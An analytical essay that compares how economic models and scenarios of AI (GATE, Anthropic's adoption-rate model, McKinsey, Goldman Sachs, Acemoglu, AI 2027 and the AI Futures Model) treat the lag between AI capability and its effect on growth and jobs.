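Actual world growth has been ordinary. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) gives 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, and forecasts 3.4% for 2027. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that, in the IMF's view, AI has so far raised demand through spending on equipment, and its effect on productivity remains to be seen.

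Actual investment is even further from GATE's path. The planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly all of the world's savings, which are about 27% of output. Epoch AI estimates that the major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth of that. Spending has risen since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the GATE paper's price of $30,000 per H100, that would be $60 billion in a quarter. It would take about a hundred suppliers of that size to reach $25 trillion a year.

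Growth in GATE's default run requires the enormous investment first, so the missing lag does not by itself explain the missing growth. For AI to do 30% of tasks, the largest training run must grow nearly 5,000-fold in effective compute. GATE's planner can start quickly because it can put all the world's chips for running AI into one training run. At the beginning of 2025, those chips could perform 10^28 operations a year, 200 times as many as the largest training run used. Because real companies each own only some of the chips and train competing systems, Benzell would divide GATE's training figures by five.

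Without the planner, the model's curve implies very little change by 2026. The largest training run has to grow about 230-fold before the share of tasks automated rises above 10%. The GATE paper puts the current trend at about five orders of magnitude of compute per decade, and at that rate the growth would take nearly five years. If better algorithms add another 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it would take about two and a half. Either way, a version of GATE with realistic investment and no adoption lag would also have shown ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026. The growth figures are therefore good evidence that the planner does not invest as the world does, but we can't infer much from them about the length of the lag.

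The long flat stretch at 10% is doubtful, since AI systems in late 2026 can do work that early 2025 systems could not. If AI can already do far more than a tenth of tasks, there is some lag between what it can do and its effect on output. Measuring that lag with GATE would require entering actual investment and comparing the resulting growth with actual growth. The model doesn't allow this, because its planner chooses how much to invest. Benzell says he had asked Epoch AI a year earlier to let users set the saving rate.

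Potlogea and Ho instead take the gap in investment as a sign that the world may be investing too little in AI. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, and they reason that AI would capture much of this once it could do all the work, which would justify vast spending now. But GATE assumes that these gains arrive as soon as AI is capable of the work and there are chips to run it. If firms took another ten or twenty years to hand the work over, the gains would be worth less today and would justify less investment. Potlogea and Ho include expected regulatory barriers to adoption among the possible reasons why investors spend less than the planner. To the extent that such barriers explain the low investment, investors expect a lag, and they may be right.

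The AI Futures Project reports that GATE gives AGI in 2034 with median parameters, a date that has attracted more attention than the figures for 2027. It comes from setting each parameter to its median, not from taking the median of many simulated dates, and it depends on the planner's investment. It is also a capability date, since a note by Potlogea and Ho explains that full automation means AI can perform any labour task, not that it actually performs all of them. The note is easy to miss, and readers could easily infer the opposite from the growth figures, because output in GATE responds immediately to new abilities.

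### Would adding a lag force the result?

Potlogea and Ho call the default run "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also acknowledge the criticism that GATE does not explicitly model the diffusion of technology through the economy. Epoch AI's documentation warns that the model's numbers are unreliable and are not the organisation's forecasts. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and some may be errors by the program that searches for the planner's best plan.

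The GATE paper gives a methodological reason for leaving the model as it is. The more bottlenecks modellers add to moderate a model's results, the stronger the suspicion that they are forcing it to produce a result they chose in advance. GATE's three frictions are optional for this reason.

This is a fair objection to one way of adding a lag. Someone who tried different lags until growth in 2027 came out at 3% would learn nothing from the 3%. But a modeller can instead estimate the lag from data on how quickly firms have taken up AI and earlier technologies, without looking at the growth that results. Epoch AI set other parameters this way, such as the two years for expanding chip production. A lag of zero is also an assumption. Potlogea and Ho offer no evidence for it, and they don't believe its consequences.

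The GATE paper also argues that growth stays fast when frictions are added, but the frictions it tests act on investment and on the movement of workers. If AI could do 40% of tasks and nobody changed jobs, unlimited AI labour could raise output by at most 67% in GATE's equations, with ordinary capital held constant. If firms used AI for only a fifth of those tasks, the limit would be 9%. The 12% growth rate is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which firms adopt AI slowly.

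Another argument is that GATE is criticised from both directions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks it is far too cautious. He thinks its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is much faster or better than people, and its 95th-percentile scenario is slower than his median expectation. GATE also leaves out any help AI might give to research outside AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that confident sceptics and confident believers are both probably wrong. That is reasonable, but the errors don't cancel, because Greenblatt's complaint is mainly about how soon AI becomes very capable, while the missing lag is about how soon people use it. If both criticisms are right, the capability date should be earlier and the impact date further behind it. A model that makes the two dates coincide gets the gap between them wrong, however accurate its dates are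 on average.

The economist Ben Golub, in a largely favourable review that Epoch AI published, does not mention diffusion. His main criticism is that GATE fixes how strongly AI and human work depend on each other, though this will probably change as AI improves. An AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace that professional. He also suggests adding taxes and subsidies on investment, and asks for a better explanation of the adjustment costs. Automation may also create new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. Golub accepts that modelling these tasks may be too much for this paper, but wants it to discuss more fully how ignoring them affects the main predictions.

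Golub's main point still bears on the lag, because once a law firm has redesigned its workflow around AI, a partner's approval may no longer hold up every contract. A model could capture some of that reorganisation by making human and AI work easier to substitute for each other over time, but in GATE the bottleneck stays equally tight throughout.

Benzell and Fradkin come closest to asking for a lag. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubts that anyone could overcome all the obstacles in two years, including housing, clinical trials and patients' willingness to let robots operate on them. He adds that firms often spend years reorganising before a new technology shows up in output, so the work they are doing now might not affect GDP for five or ten years.

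Benzell considers how 20% growth could happen. Even if AGI arrived the next day, he says, it could not take over physical work by 2027, so it would have to automate all the work that people can do remotely, which he puts at a quarter of the total. Under GATE's equations this would be enough, since unlimited AI labour on a quarter of tasks could raise output by up to 60%. But Benzell does not find it believable that firms would hand over all of that work within two years. He objects to the speed of adoption, though he allows some chance of an intelligence explosion in the next few years.

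The one-in-a-thousand figure is a judgement, and neither economist estimates a lag to replace GATE's zero. Their experiments with the website are more informative. Fradkin narrowed the effective FLOP gap from 55% of the distance to 40%, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website would accept and still got 10% growth in 2030. Neither found a scenario in which AI becomes very capable and the economy changes slowly, which a tool for exploring scenarios should be able to produce.

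Benzell suggests adding a government policy parameter that changes how much automation a given amount of compute produces, to represent occupational licensing, regulation and safety checks. The GATE paper lists a similar idea for future versions, rules against automating certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges. But regulation is only one cause of slow adoption, and Benzell's parameter would mix what AI can do with what it is legally allowed to do. A simpler change would keep the automation function as it is and multiply its result by a separate rate of use, as Korinek and colleagues do.

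## How do economic models that include an adoption rate set it?

Korinek and colleagues' model, built at the AI company Anthropic and published in September 2026, has a separate adoption rate. Banks, consultancies and public bodies have forecast AI's economic effects in much the same way for several years. They estimate how much work AI could do, then assume how much of it AI will do by some date. The second figure is mostly a choice, usually based on how long electricity or computers took to spread, and it can affect the forecast as much as the estimate of AI's abilities.

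### Five inputs

The model covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and describes AI with five numbers, which can be illustrated with contract review. The first is the share of tasks that AI affects, which includes contract review because AI is good enough to help with it. The second is diffusion, which is 40% because lawyers use AI on 40 of every 100 contracts. The third is the gain, which is a cut of about 36% in the cost of reviewing each of those 40 contracts. The other 60 cost the same as before. The fourth is the share of AI's work that it does alone, which is 75% because AI reviews 30 of the 40 contracts by itself and helps a lawyer with the other ten. The fifth is the number of new tasks for people, such as checking an AI's work, that appear for each task AI takes over.

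In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of American workers. It leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. The table gives the inputs for its three scenarios and the results at the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
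| Diffusion across those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

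Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year and unemployment would be 3.8%. Growth in the extreme scenario is more than three times the 4.7% the United States reached in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, but about half the 30% that counts as explosive growth.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language version of the paper, the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and fast adoption by firms. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

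### Where the diffusion values come from

Diffusion starts at 10% in mid-2026 in all three scenarios. The evidence comes mainly from a US Census Bureau survey of businesses, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In 23% of firms, workers used generative AI in their own tasks. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that have adopted AI use it for few tasks, and only some of the time. They were clearly right to adjust downward, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement.

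The 2030 values of 20%, 40% and 60% are assumptions. The paper describes them as slower than the recent spread of language models and notes that earlier technologies spread much more slowly still, but it doesn't derive them from either comparison.

A logistic curve, the usual S-shape, connects the start to the end:

d(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here d is diffusion, t₀ is the date when it reaches 50%, and κ sets how steep the curve is. The starting value and the 2030 value determine κ and t₀. The modellers choose the 2030 value directly, so the measured starting value has little influence on the results for 2030. If diffusion in mid-2026 were 5%, the curve would be steeper but would reach the same 2030 value.

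If the paper's three curves continued past 2030, diffusion would take about 19 years to rise from 10% to 90% in the modest scenario, nine in the substantial one and six in the extreme one. It would reach 90% in about 2045, 2035 and 2032 respectively. The paper doesn't give these figures, but they follow from its formula.

These figures understate how fast adoption is in the extreme scenario. The simulations apply the same diffusion to every affected task, however recently AI became able to do it. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks that AI affects rises from 14% to 50% in three and a half years, and almost a fifth of the affected tasks are added in the last year. Even if people used AI for every instance of the original 14% by 2030, they would have to use it for 44% of instances of the newer tasks to bring the average up to 60%. A law firm that took two or three years to trust a new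 tool would adopt it too slowly to fit this scenario.

The share of tasks that AI affects has a different problem, which is that it starts as a measure of use and ends as a measure of ability. Its starting value of 14% comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at work. A task counts only if people already use Claude for it to a significant extent, and use that only assists a worker counts half. The 2030 values come from ratings of which tasks language models could feasibly do. They therefore include tasks that AI could already do in 2026 but that the starting value left out because hardly anyone used AI for them. Some of the apparent growth in AI's abilities is thus the end of a deployment lag. The model has no separate number for that lag, and diffusion represents only the adoption lag.

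Diffusion also doesn't respond to anything else in the model. Firms would probably adopt AI faster if it doubled productivity than if it added a third, but the modellers have to raise both the productivity gain and diffusion by hand. Rising unemployment doesn't slow adoption either. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that the scenarios leave out political obstacles such as opposition to data centres. A user who expects such obstacles can lower diffusion, but has to guess by how much.

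### From diffusion to GDP

The paper gives an approximate formula for AI's effect on output per worker:

gain in output ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ(s_K/s_L)Δr

The first five symbols are the inputs: m is the share of tasks AI affects, d is diffusion, a is the gain on a logarithmic scale, ψ is the share of its work that AI does alone, and ρ is the number of new tasks per automated task. The elasticity σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another, and its value of 0.5 means that tasks don't substitute very easily. Capital's share of income (s_K) is 0.4 and labour's share (s_L) is 0.6. The rise in the cost of renting capital is Δr.

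In the substantial scenario m is 0.30, d is 0.40, a is 0.45, ψ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.25. The four terms are then:

- 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054. This is the saving on work done with AI, including the ordinary investment that a more productive economy attracts.
- 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.068. Capital takes over the automated work, which frees people to produce other things.
- 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.020, which is subtracted. As automated work gets cheaper, some spending moves to the tasks people still do, so automation draws in less capital.
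- 0.5 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.045 = 0.015, also subtracted. Demand for capital makes it about 4.5% more expensive to rent.

The total is about 0.086, or a 9% rise in output. The full simulation gives 8.3%, partly because some workers displaced by AI are still looking for jobs in 2030.

Less than half of this 8.3% gain comes from higher productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, which rises by 3.1%. Most of the rest comes from a capital stock 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. The same level of use would therefore produce a smaller gain if data centres and other equipment arrived slowly. When the modellers make the supply of capital much less responsive, the gain falls to 6.4%.

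Every term depends on diffusion, including the last, because greater use raises the cost of capital. Halving diffusion roughly halves the gain. The formula also contains m and d only as a product, so if AI affects 60% of tasks and people use it for a fifth of their instances, output is the same as if AI affects 12% of tasks and people use it every time. Only the first economy, though, could raise output much further without better AI.

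### Changing diffusion alone

All the scenarios raise AI ability and diffusion together, and no run pairs one scenario's abilities with another's diffusion, so the published results don't show how much each contributes. The paper's robustness runs vary only the supply of capital and how quickly wages adjust. Another run, in a footnote, combines the substantial scenario's abilities and diffusion with a labour market closer to the extreme scenario's.

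The table below uses the paper's equations to show the effect of changing diffusion while every other input stays at its modest or extreme value. To simplify the arithmetic, the calculation assumes that all displaced workers have found new jobs and leaves out AI's small effect on research.

| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Diffusion of 20% | Diffusion of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs from the modest scenario | +1.6% | +5% |
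| Other inputs from the extreme scenario | +12% | +43% |

The bottom-right figure is higher than the paper's 32% because in the full simulation many displaced workers are unemployed or still in the wrong occupation.

With the extreme scenario's AI, cutting diffusion from 60% to 20% removes almost three quarters of the gain. This is a larger change than in any of the published robustness runs, where the biggest drop in the extreme scenario's gain is from 32% to 21%, when capital is scarce. AI ability has an even larger effect than diffusion in the table, but changing ability means changing four inputs at once instead of one.

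Adoption is uncertain enough that Korinek and colleagues consider rates from 20% to 60%. Two people who agree about how good AI will be in 2030 could therefore still disagree about whether GDP will be 12% or 43% higher.

### What the public expects

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for the paper. Respondents first said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, "regardless of whether people or companies will actually use AI to do it". The tasks ranged from routine business emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. In a separate question, respondents gave the share of tasks within AI's ability that they expected people to regularly use it for at work. Each respondent answered about either 2027 or 2030, and the estimates use the 2030 answers.

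The median respondent expected AI to be capable of six of the eight tasks by 2030. The modellers convert this into AI affecting 44% of the economy's tasks, close to the extreme scenario. But the median answer on use was 40%, the same as in the substantial scenario, so the public expects a larger gap between ability and use than any of the three scenarios has. The middle half of answers on use ranged from 22% to 61%.

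Under the model, the respondents' answers imply that GDP in 2030 would be 8.6% higher than without AI, with a middle range of 3% to 19%. Anthropic gives a rounder figure of 10% for the typical respondent. Respondents were not asked to forecast GDP, and these figures cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions the model needs.

The model's inputs depend heavily on which survey answers are used. When the survey asked people in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27% of their hours by 2030, but their answers about the eight listed tasks implied 71%. If 27% is right for cognitive work in general, AI would affect about 17% of the economy's tasks instead of 44%. With diffusion at 40%, it would do 7% of all work instead of 18%. People often expect a new technology to change other people's work more than their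 own, and the survey can't show which answer is more accurate.

The survey question about use doesn't quite match the model either. It is about the share of tasks that people will regularly use AI for, but diffusion is the share of task instances in which they use it. If a lawyer uses AI on every second contract, a respondent could reasonably count all of contract review. The survey's 40% may therefore correspond to a lower diffusion in the model.

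### Earlier forecasts with an adoption curve

The McKinsey Global Institute treats the lag in the most detail. Its 2017 automation model takes each work activity through four stages. The technology first has to reach the required level of performance. Developers then have to build a product, and the product has to become cheaper than the workers it would replace. Finally, adoption follows an S-curve. The second and third stages correspond to the deployment lag and the fourth to the adoption lag. For the fourth stage, McKinsey looked at a set of earlier technologies, which took about eight to 28 years to go from coming on the market to near-complete adoption.

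In 2017, McKinsey's model gave a date of about 2055 for the automation of half of all work activities, give or take 20 years. In 2023, after the arrival of generative AI, McKinsey changed the range to 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The forecast moved about a decade earlier mainly because AI had reached the required performance sooner than expected, which changed the first stage of the model. There was little new evidence about how quickly firms adopt technology.

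In McKinsey's latest report, *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) give a higher estimate: existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American work hours, 44% through software and 13% through robots. The estimate includes technology that has worked only in a laboratory, and they say adoption may take decades. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and industrial robots took about as long. Cloud computing became widely available in the mid-2000s, but by 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications there.

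Even so, Yee and colleagues expect AI and robots to generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030 in their midpoint adoption scenario. That is a little under a tenth of current US output, roughly the size of the gain in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

The Anthropic curves fit McKinsey's historical range if both are measured from the same starting point. Language models came into wide use after late 2022, so diffusion took about three and a half years to reach 10%. Adding that to the earlier figures gives roughly 10, 12 and 23 years to reach 90% in the extreme, substantial and modest scenarios. Even the extreme curve is no faster than the fastest of McKinsey's precedents. But McKinsey measures each activity separately, starting when a product exists, whereas in the Anthropic model a new task starts at the average level of diffusion. The extreme scenario would be much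 faster than anything in the historical range if measured by McKinsey's method.

Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani published probably the best-known forecast of this kind in March 2023. According to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review by Fruits and Stout (2026) for the International Center for Law & Economics, the forecast was a 7% rise in annual world output, or about $7 trillion, over ten years. US productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster. Briggs and Kodnani used the electric motor and the personal computer as precedents. In both cases, productivity growth picked up about 20 years after the technology appeared, when around half of businesses were using it.

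Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 1.5-point annual gain covers the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, and the original report didn't say when that would be. Later in 2023, Goldman added AI to its long-run growth forecasts, with a measurable effect in the United States from 2027. Korinek and colleagues compare their substantial scenario to the 1.5-point figure. The annual rates match, but the dates match less well, because Goldman's gain starts after widespread adoption, whereas the substantial scenario has most of its gain by 2030, when diffusion is still only 40%.

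In a 2024 OECD forecast, Filippucci, Gal and Schief assumed that AI adoption would reach between 23% and 40% after ten years, within the range suggested by earlier technologies such as electricity and computers. AI would then add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual US productivity growth. Their 2025 update extends the method to the other G7 countries. They expect smaller gains in several of them, partly because firms there adopt AI more slowly.

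The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in 2025 that AI would affect about 10% of American GDP in the short run and 15% after two decades of partial adoption, as Fruits and Stout report. It expected average savings on labour costs to rise from 25% to 40% as the tools improve. Wider adoption therefore multiplies the gain by 1.5 and better tools multiply it by 1.6, so the two matter about equally. Korinek and colleagues group this forecast with Goldman's, although it is much lower. Saving 25% on a tenth of GDP would be worth at most 2.5% of GDP, which is nearer to Korinek and colleagues' own modest scenario.

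### Acemoglu's limit on what pays

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the lowest of the well-known estimates. He calculates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. He then assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of those tasks within the decade. This leaves 4.6% of tasks, and a cost saving of about 14% on each gives

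0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images) that compared the cost of building a system with the wages it would save. For example, a small bakery could use a camera to check its ingredients, but the system would cost more than the wages for the few minutes of work it replaced.

Acemoglu's 23% has the same role in his calculation as diffusion has in the Anthropic model, but it represents the limit on where AI would be profitable. He assumes that within ten years firms will use AI everywhere it is profitable. His forecast is low because of that limit, even though he assumes fairly quick adoption.

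Acemoglu's adoption rate is based on computer vision, which is a weakness. A computer vision system often needs its own cameras, training data and engineering for each site, so small firms can't recover the cost. A language model is a general product that firms can rent by the month, so the share of tasks where it is profitable could be much higher, and prices have fallen since. If firms could profitably use AI for all of the 20% of tasks it affects, the same calculation would give a gain of 2.9%. That is still modest, because the estimate also depends on that 20% share and on a small saving per task. Acemoglu lowers his figure further for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because no one can easily check whether the result is right.

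### What a fixed horizon does

A forecast with a fixed end date estimates how large the effect will be by then. If adoption is slow, the estimate will be small, and readers can't tell from it whether the effect will grow later.

In the earlier combination of the extreme scenario's AI and 20% diffusion, for example, GDP in 2030 is 12% higher than without AI and, by the same equations, is growing at about 6% a year. The figures for the substantial scenario are similar, at 8.3% and 5.4%, so a reader would probably conclude that AI had turned out to be moderately powerful. But if diffusion stayed on the modest curve, it would reach 60% nearly eight years later, in late 2037. The AI would then have at least the effect that it has in the extreme scenario in 2030. The model can't show this because it stops in 2030.

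Ten-year forecasts also depend on both the size of the eventual gain and the speed of adoption. If firms took 20 years instead of ten to reach Acemoglu's 23%, and progress were even, his method would give 0.33% for the first decade. That is half the original 0.66%, although the eventual gain would be the same. Someone comparing the two forecasts could mistake the longer lag for a weaker technology.

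The Penn Wharton forecast has AI raising GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Stopping at 2035 would have left out more than half of the effect. Goldman's 2023 forecast avoids this problem by starting its ten years at widespread adoption, so a longer lag delays the gain but doesn't shrink it. But dating the gain then requires a separate estimate of when adoption will be widespread.

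A short horizon can also include the costs of adoption and miss the benefits. Fruits and Stout describe the "productivity J-curve", an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money on training and redesigning their work. Little of this appears as output, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. In the Anthropic model, the gain arrives as soon as someone uses AI for a task. If the J-curve applies to AI, output in 2030 could be lower than the model gives for the same level of diffusion, then grow faster after the model's horizon ends.

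Diffusion may be a more useful guide to what happens after a forecast ends than the growth rate at that point. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference in output between their scenarios comes after 2027, but their curves already put diffusion at 14%, 19% and 25% by the end of that year. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how rapidly AI is spreading through the economy. Distinguishing the three paths that early would require better data than the share of firms that use AI, because the curves describe the share of work.

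## How do AI 2027 and similar forecasts get from capability to economic change?

Scenario writers choose the month when a product comes out and the month when people start to lose their jobs, instead of setting an adoption rate. The lag is the time between the arrival of the AI that makes each event possible and the event itself, so readers have to calculate it from the dates.

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-writers in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it develops models from Agent-0 to Agent-5, each better than the last at AI research. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, and the later dates given here come from the one in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down. By December 2027 in that ending, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human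 at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and his co-writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

### The economic timetable

The table pairs the main economic events with the ability each one depends on.

| Economic event | Matching ability | Interval | Reason or trigger in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain releases Agent-1, early 2026 | Agent-1, late 2025 | A few months | Rivals match OpenBrain's older public model |
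| Junior programmers struggle to find work, late 2026 | Agent-1, late 2025 | About a year | OpenBrain sells a version ten times cheaper and easier to adapt |
| OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini and firms almost stop hiring programmers, July 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder, March 2027 | Four months | OpenBrain keeps the full model for research, then responds to rivals' releases |
| The public gets Agent-5, which starts to transform the economy, by mid-2028 | Superintelligence, December 2027 | About six months | OpenBrain first has to show that Agent-5 refuses malicious requests |
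| Special economic zones make a million robots a month, end of 2028 | Superintelligence, December 2027 | About a year | Someone has to build or convert the factories |
| Most people's work is no longer needed, late 2029 | Superintelligence, December 2027 | About two years | The robot economy has to grow |

In AI 2027, most of the delay until 2028 comes from one company, OpenBrain, deciding when to release its models. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 when it is new because it wants the model for its own research, further training is still improving it, and a few months often pass between internal results and a release, partly because of safety testing. In May 2027, American officials are somewhat reassured that the strongest models are still inside the company, because this gives them time before any job losses.

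In AI 2027, there is almost no lag inside OpenBrain because the company uses each model for AI research as soon as it is good enough. By June 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. Businesses outside the company can use a model only after OpenBrain chooses to sell it.

In AI 2027, adoption is very fast once a product is on sale. Firms almost stop hiring programmers in the same month Agent-3-mini comes out, and by December 2027, five months later, GDP is "ballooning". By contrast, even the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues has people in 2030 using AI in only 60% of the cases where it could help.

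AI 2027 includes some delays in putting AI and its inventions to use, but none of them holds up the main events. The first AI assistants of 2025 struggle to find users. The US Department of Defense integrates OpenBrain's models slowly because of its procurement rules. In 2028, new medicines go through the Food and Drug Administration faster than ever, but still far more slowly than the AI invents them.

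AI 2027 explains why adoption is fast once Agent-5, a superintelligent AI, arrives. People who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who use it. Copies of Agent-5 in government manage the transition so well that workers are happy for AI to replace them. America and China set up special economic zones to speed their military build-up, where governments waive red tape and investors put in trillions of dollars. Factory workers there need little training because Agent-5 tells them what to do through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Each of these developments removes a familiar cause of slow adoption, and each needs an AI far better than people at persuasion, planning or management.

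This explanation doesn't cover the second half of 2027. Agent-3-mini is a cheap remote worker, better than a typical OpenBrain employee, but it doesn't run governments or waive regulations. A law firm that bought it in July would still need time to test it and to settle who is liable for its mistakes. AI 2027 evidently expects firms to find this hard, since it describes a boom in consultants who help businesses integrate AI. It still has GDP rising fast by Christmas, helped in the last weeks by products that Agent-5 designed. These five months are the least supported interval in the scenario.

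### What the forecasters calculated and what they narrated

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, gives a calculation for the scenario's capability dates. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long three further steps take. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long human researchers would need without AI's help and without more computing power for training. They then guess how much AI speeds up the research at the start and end of the step, and simulate the result.

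AI 2027 estimates, for example, that a superhuman coder makes progress in algorithms five times as fast as people working alone, and that a superhuman AI researcher makes it 25 times as fast. Getting from the first to the second would take people alone about four years, but with AI's growing help it takes about four months. The next step would take people 19 years, but with AI it also takes about four months. The last step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years but takes about five months, because by then AI speeds up research several hundredfold.

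AI 2027 dates superintelligence to December 2027, four months before its own supplement's median of April 2028. The supplement's 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the estimates rely heavily on intuition, and their 80% range for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

A reader who disagrees with the capability dates can change a number and see how the forecast changes, but can't do this with the economic dates. The supplement's milestones are all abilities, and its calculation doesn't include customers. The product launches, job losses and factories come from the writers' judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then it mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms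 and test scores. The writers think AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower during 2027 than in the story, but they give no such range for how quickly the economy responds.

Robot production is partly an exception, because AI 2027 briefly discusses how fast a robot economy could grow. The human economy doubles about every 20 years. A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might also copy itself in less than a year. Some insects and plants double in weeks. AI 2027 estimates a doubling time of about a year for the special economic zones on their own, and less while they can buy supplies from the human economy. It also compares the first factories to the car plants that were converted to make tanks and planes in the Second World War.

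Economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, over a few years. Starting from 3% a year, that means growth of around 100% a year, about three times the threshold for explosive growth. The car factory comparison is weak support for this, because a car factory makes cars rather than more car factories, and the comparison leaves out the weight of the other plants that supply its steel, chips and machine tools. It also doesn't cover how long the first robot factory takes to build, which is the part of the lag that matters for an impact date in 2028.

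### The AI Futures Model dates abilities

The group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, replaced these calculations in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The new model simulates AI research at a leading company in three stages. AI first takes over coding, then the choice and interpretation of experiments, and then improves itself without human researchers. The model's milestones include:

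- An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that the company would keep even if the price were losing all its human software engineers.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher makes all the company's human researchers obsolete.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) can do nearly any cognitive task as well as the leading human specialists, or better.
- Superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

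All of these are capability dates. Even the AC milestone, which sounds like a staffing decision, depends on what the company would choose if forced to, so the company could reach it and still keep every engineer. The AI Futures Project warns that the model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, which makes the TED-AI date less reliable than the AC date.

When the forecasters manually adjust for the missing automation outside AI research, they do so only because a more automated economy would produce chips faster and so speed up AI progress. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, allows for faster chip production by capping the time from AC to TED-AI at ten, five or two years in three quarters of his simulations. The wider economy therefore affects these forecasts only by making the capability date earlier. None of the adjustments estimate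 when law firms or hospitals would use the resulting AI.

Since August, the forecasters have preferred to predict when the AC milestone will arrive using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple version in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. On these estimates, uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the AC would arrive in spring 2028.

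Uplift depends on what engineers at AI companies actually do with AI, so it already includes any delay in adoption at those companies. If the engineers ignored a good coding tool for six months, uplift would be lower during that time. This is an encouraging feature of the method, but it covers only a few thousand people, who are probably the fastest adopters in the world.

The August update also redefined the project's dates to assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. (It also made the model allow for the time it takes to train a new system.) Before that, the project's documents implied that the forecasters allowed for such slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it and some assumed there would be none. To estimate when AI will affect the economy, a reader now has to add any deliberate delay in building the AI, and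 the lag in using it, to the project's date.

The forecast dates have moved a great deal. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the newest forecasts. All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

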